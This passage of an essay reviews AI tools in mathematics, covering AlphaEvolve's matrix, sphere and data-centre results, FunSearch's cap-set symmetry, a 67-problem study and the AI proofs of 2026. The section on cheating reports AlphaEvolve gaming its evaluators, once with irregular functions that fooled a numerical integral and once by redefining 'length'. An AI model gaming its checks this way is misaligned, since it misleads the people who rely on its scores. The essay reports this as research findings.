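Moosbauer and Kauers told Heaven that they expected the matrix results to have practical value. Davis, writing on 2 June 2025, doubted it. According to the white paper, the new methods for three of the 14 sizes, including 4 × 4, use complex numbers even if the matrices are real. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so Davis estimated that the 4 × 4 method might take from 50 to 144 real multiplications, compared with Strassen's 49.

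Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered that objection within about two weeks. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, they found a change of coordinates that turns all the coefficients of AlphaEvolve's method into fractions. They did the same for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, where AlphaEvolve had reduced the number of multiplications from 66 to 63. The remaining complex case, a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 8 matrix in 96 multiplications, needs no separate work because one can split the wider matrix in half and use the 48-multiplication method twice. The new version requires division by 2, which is impossible in arithmetic modulo 2, so it doesn't replace AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method there.

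| 4 × 4 method | Multiplications | Numbers it works with | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | any | yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | any | no |
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | any | yes |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | modulo 2 only | yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | complex | yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | any that allow halving | yes |

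Counting only multiplications makes all the fast methods look better than they are, because they do more additions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, present a variant that uses 48 multiplications and 284 other operations, mostly additions. That makes 332 operations, compared with 112 for the school method, which uses 64 multiplications and 48 additions. The fast method is therefore likely to be slower for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices on an ordinary processor. It does better on large matrices, where multiplying two blocks takes far more operations than adding them. If the variant is applied all the way down to single numbers, it needs fewer operations than the school method once the matrices have roughly 2,200 rows. Programs can lower that threshold by switching to the school method for small blocks.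 Dumas and colleagues also give a version that does some of the additions in advance and needs about 30% fewer operations on very large matrices.

Fast methods also tend to lose accuracy, because computers round off at every step and the extra additions spread the errors. By one standard measure, the guaranteed limit on the 2026 variant's error grows more slowly than its rivals', like n to the power 2.335, compared with 2.577 for the most accurate seven-multiplication method and 2.628 for the 2025 version. By another measure, Strassen's original method still has the best guarantee. In tests on random matrices, the new variant was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods. Kauers's expectation of practical use is therefore more plausible than it was in June 2025, but it has not been demonstrated, because the tests did not measure running time.

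### One more sphere in 11 dimensions

In three dimensions, at most 12 equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. Isaac Newton believed this, but mathematicians did not prove it until 1953. In 11 dimensions, the largest known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Anyone can verify it by checking that each sphere's centre is two radii from the central sphere's centre and that none of the 175,528 pairs of outer centres is closer together than that.

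The best upper bound Davis could find was 868, so the extra sphere closed about 0.36% of the gap, close to the 0.4% FunSearch had closed for the cap set capacity. Davis found the method behind the earlier record of 592 more interesting. Mikhail Ganzhinov had reached it through a study of geometric symmetries that also gave records in two other dimensions, and the 11-dimensional case took up one paragraph of his 26-page paper. Davis had not yet heard what experts in the field thought, but his comparison shows that the larger number need not come from the more fruitful method.

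### Gains inside Google

Heaven's May headline was about "real-world problems", and for these usefulness matters most. The largest reported gain is in assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are half idle, so a bad assignment leaves capacity stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

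score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −2.2 if the job would take 10% of each, and −5.8 if it would take 10% of the free processor capacity and 50% of the free memory. The formula therefore favours machines that have plenty of room and on which the job would take similar shares of both resources.

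Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then deployed it across all of Google's data centres. They report that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The comparison is with Google's previous formula, so "better than humans" here means better than Google's engineers had done for Google's workloads. The researchers preferred the new formula to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers can read and debug a formula.

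The other headline figure is a 1% cut in the time it takes to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve achieved this by changing how a program divides large matrices into tiles that suit the chip. It didn't change the arithmetic, so the gain is unrelated to the 48-multiplication method. The program ran 23% faster on average than with the rules experts had designed. According to the white paper, days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, but in the announcement Novikov and colleagues say they replaced weeks of engineering.

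A third example was weaker than it sounded. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but ordinary design software later caught the same redundancy independently. The change was correct and useful, but Google would probably have made it without AlphaEvolve.

Google made all these measurements itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them. Davis felt unable to judge them in depth but thought them impressive, which seems reasonable. Google has little reason to run a worse scheduler in its own data centres, and this one had been in use for over a year when Heaven wrote. But the 0.7% figure is an average Google reported when announcing its own product, and the white paper gives no margin of error.

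By May 2026 the list of uses was much longer. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in designing Google's chips, and that it cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. AlphaEvolve also improved a Google DNA-sequencing program, reducing its errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Davis had written that there was "zero evidence" of any use in science outside mathematics. There is now some evidence, though it still comes from Google and its partners.

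Independent tests have become easier. The programmer Asankhaya Sharma had already released OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve, when Davis finished his notes. By May 2026, companies such as FM Logistic were using AlphaEvolve itself on their own problems, two months before Google made it generally available.

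## Whether the results add to mathematical understanding

In Heaven's May 2025 article, Jakob Moosbauer praised AlphaEvolve's versatility but said it gives little theoretical insight into how it reaches its solutions. For example, anyone can check that its method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices gives the right answer with 48 multiplications, but the method doesn't explain why 48 are enough.

Having a correct object is different from knowing why it exists. In eight dimensions, FunSearch started from the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. A computer can confirm that no three of them lie on a line by testing all 2,763,520 triples, but an argument can also explain why. In each coordinate, the three points of a line either share one value or have the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order. If no coordinate is 2, the three points must agree in every coordinate, which makes them the same point.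 This argument works in every dimension, which the computer's check of the eight-dimensional case doesn't show.

Many mathematicians care more about the argument than the result. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the topologist Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. By that standard, a new record still has to lead to understanding.

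### A symmetry in FunSearch's code

FunSearch adds more to mathematical understanding than I would expect from Moosbauer's remark about AlphaEvolve, because its programs are short enough for people to read. The program that generates the 512-point cap set checks whether the same value appears at equal distances from the two ends of a vector. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this check to write out the set by hand, and noticed that it resembles the classical 112-point set in six dimensions.

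The more productive clue came from the admissible set with n = 12, one of the sets of instructions for assembling large cap sets. The program that built it treats the coordinates in four groups of three: (0, 4, 8), (1, 5, 9), (2, 6, 10) and (3, 7, 11). The researchers then checked the set itself and found the same pattern. If a vector in the set has the entries a, b, c in one group, the set also contains the vectors with b, c, a and c, a, b in that group and the same entries everywhere else.

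They could now search only for sets with this symmetry. Three coordinates can hold 27 combinations of entries, but rotation sorts these into 11 classes, and the search can accept or reject a whole class at once. With 24 coordinates, or eight groups of three, the 3²⁴ possible vectors (about 282 billion) fall into 11⁸ classes (about 214 million), even before one applies the other rules. This narrower search produced the 2.2202 bound.

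Davis calls this the most interesting part of the project and gives "99.99% of the credit" to Jordan Ellenberg, the team's cap set expert, who he says spotted the symmetry. He treats that credit as obvious, and it fits his low view of the language model's part, since nothing in FunSearch could recognise a symmetry as a fact worth using elsewhere. Romera-Paredes and colleagues present the episode as a model of collaboration, in which the search produces a solution and people notice something in it that they use to refine the search. They point out that symmetric solutions are rare, but FunSearch tended to find them because they take less code to describe.

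Davis is right if credit belongs to whoever understood something. But he says that nobody had recognised the symmetry before, which presumably includes Ellenberg, so the program must have contributed more than 0.01% of what made the discovery possible. Both sides agree on the main condition, that people could read the output. Davis doubts that anyone could predict whether something similar will happen again, because the history of AI in mathematics is full of one-offs.

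### Sixty-seven problems

In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the largest test of AlphaEvolve by mathematicians. They tried it on 67 solved and open problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Unlike the original white paper, theirs reports every problem they attempted, including the failures.

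For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for better constructions. This approach can set records, but it is a poor way to find explanations. One problem concerns the convolution of a non-negative function with itself, which blends the function with shifted copies of itself. The goal is to find how close the result can come to a flat block, as measured by a constant that cannot exceed 1. Mathematicians tentatively conjecture that the constant is strictly below 1. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces, so irregular that it is hard to plot. The function does not indicate whether the conjecture is true or why.

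The team also used a "generalizer mode", in which AlphaEvolve had to write one program that works for every size of the problem and received a score averaged over many sizes. This led to the study's best evidence of understanding. Take the points whose d coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set is a collection of these points that contains a full line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest one. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It has at most

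p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which for p = 5 comes to 53 of the 125 available. Deep Think, a Google model built for long reasoning, derived a formula for the size and proved it. AlphaProof, a third Google system, then turned the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The scored runs had covered only particular primes, but the proof covers infinitely many. The improvement itself is small, because the first two terms of the formula match the best construction already known.

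In four dimensions, the explanation was more interesting than the record, and an AI system supplied part of it. Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, a family of equations central to number theory. That connection accounts for a leftover term that grows like p to the power 3/2. However, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it. They also found that AlphaEvolve's construction was close to one in an existing paper, which nobody had explicitly given it.

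A related problem went more like the FunSearch episode. For every point x in the space, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through x, except possibly x itself. AlphaEvolve built one in three dimensions out of complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse even with Deep Think. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added probabilistic ideas, and obtained a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the previous best. Tao wrote a separate paper about it. Another of his papers grew out of a construction found with the ordinary search approach. The programs that produced it were hard to interpret, but the construction itself could still be studied.

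So Davis's one-off has had only a few successors. Georgiev and colleagues say the full sequence from discovery to formal proof is possible only "in rare cases". They think AlphaEvolve excels at constructions that were already within reach, where all that was needed was time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights.

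### Cheating and expert advice

A high score also means little if the evaluator is weak. On the first problem the team tried, the evaluator had to approximate integrals, the areas under curves, numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one whose integral the approximation got wrong, so it received impossibly high scores. The team later avoided this on similar problems by allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes.

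Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert did it. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, scored by the square of the set's size divided by n, where lower is better. Without advice, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571. After the team showed it code for a classical family of such sets, it reached 2.6390. On a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, the team told it only how good a construction was possible, and it then found constructions of that quality, which it had failed to do before.

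Wagner also worked on *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the May 2026 study of how people use AlphaEvolve. It followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months on problems they chose. The researchers interviewed them and examined their messages and experiment logs. The mathematicians published several papers on what they found.

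Cheating was common even though another AI agent looked for loopholes before each experiment began. One participant reported that the system had invented a new kind of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. Others had trouble telling a lucky configuration from a new strategy. Because the programs could run to more than 1,000 lines, the mathematicians mostly looked at the constructions, pictures of them and the curve of scores. Some let an experiment continue after it had succeeded, hoping for a simpler solution.

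The study also suggests that people can learn something from writing the evaluator. Writing a good one requires knowing which failed attempts are close to a solution. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the score didn't show whether AlphaEvolve was getting closer. An obvious remedy was to reward it for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician objected that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", and the discussion moved on to how heavily to penalise each missed edge.

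The study's researchers all work at Google DeepMind, and they did not count how many of the 2,300 experiments led to an explanation. They concede Moosbauer's point about the field in general, writing that automated systems often generate opaque constructions that give little insight into why a result holds.

### Heaven's scouts and the forecasts of June 2025

At the end of his June 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, Heaven suggested that AlphaEvolve and PatternBoost, a tool Geordie Williamson had worked on with Meta, were best seen as "advance scouts for human intuition". He wrote that they could find new directions and dead ends, saving mathematicians months or years. This described the tools well, and Tao's work on Nikodym sets later that year fits the description almost exactly.

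Heaven went further and predicted that the true breakthroughs would still come from people. He relied mainly on Williamson, who said that inventing Go is different from playing it at a superhuman level. Williamson's example of invention was the icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces that somebody had to imagine before anyone could prove theorems about it. Martin Bridson's "very far away" verdict on the Millennium Prize Problems also supported this prediction, as did Sergei Gukov's million-line estimate for the Riemann hypothesis. Gukov thought that no AI could sift through the possible paths of that length.

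Scores on FrontierMath, a set of new and mostly secret problems by mathematicians, supported this caution. The best score Heaven reported was 19%. He also warned that it was hard to know exactly how far AI still had to go, because models already had nearly perfect scores on many of the older tests. By September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

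### Three results from 2026

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to work on ten research-level math questions. They answered over half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AI results on famous problems followed.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős showed that a square grid gives about n to the power 1 + c/log log n pairs for some constant c, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of point sets whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model, that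 Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, and that the paper has no human authors. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that excited him in itself, as quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

The role of people in the Navier–Stokes result is harder to establish. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right,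 the agents carried out a method that people had chosen. In November he and Alpöge published their own proof of blowup, without the outside force and with heavy use of AI.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement as four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed five days later and passed the independent checks that Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

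None of this was the kind of search that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve perform. An evaluator can count the unit distances in one set of points, but the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without end. Even when n is 10¹⁰⁰, log log n is only about 5.4, so no feasible count could show whether the exponent levels off above 1 or keeps falling towards it. The new systems write general arguments. Lean can check such an argument once someone has put it into the right form, but it only accepts or rejects each step and gives no graded score for how promising a failed attempt was. The FunSearch team had given the lack of such a score as its reason for leaving proofs out.

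Bridson's forecast held for 15 months. Gukov's guess of a million lines was reasonable, since it falls between the lengths of the two versions of the Riemann proof, but length turned out not to be the barrier he expected. Heaven's prediction is wrong if a breakthrough means settling a famous problem, although a person contributed much to the Riemann proof.

Williamson, however, used "breakthrough" to mean a new way of thinking, and the unit distance result supports him on this. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody had used them successfully. The magazine reports that several experts OpenAI consulted said a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample.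 Such proofs usually need ideas that also work elsewhere. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the Fields medallist Tim Gowers's observation that nearly all the most celebrated AI results had been counterexamples, but he added that the models can also prove difficult statements. The Riemann hypothesis has since become the most famous example. Readers of its proof will have to judge whether it contains a new way of thinking, and it will be easier for them to start with 76,000 lines than with 17 million.

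### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that understanding had improved, because nobody could do it without new insights. Mathematicians would then spend years giving talks and simplifying the result, until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company that treats the problem as a benchmark can get the solution without the insights or the work of explaining them. AlphaEvolve's users had met a small version of this difficulty whenever a program raised its score without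 doing the mathematics they wanted. The medallists add that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new ideas or credit earlier work, and that students learn by working on problems that AI may now solve first.

Tao signed the declaration ten months after publishing the study of 67 problems. The two are compatible because the declaration objects to the race for solutions and says that AI could enhance and speed up genuine mathematical study.

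Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections would seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks interpreting what an AI produces may require a community of mathematicians, as it sometimes does with human work.

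The unit distance result shows that willing, expert readers can come together quickly. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine mathematicians, gave a shorter, human-checked version in the same month. In July Tao published his own "digestion" of the constructions, which *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites alongside a paper that makes the new lower bound explicit. But OpenAI had asked for the nine mathematicians' paper, and the problem was one of the best known in its field. The company has also announced solutions to ten open problems at once, and each needs equally willing and expert readers.
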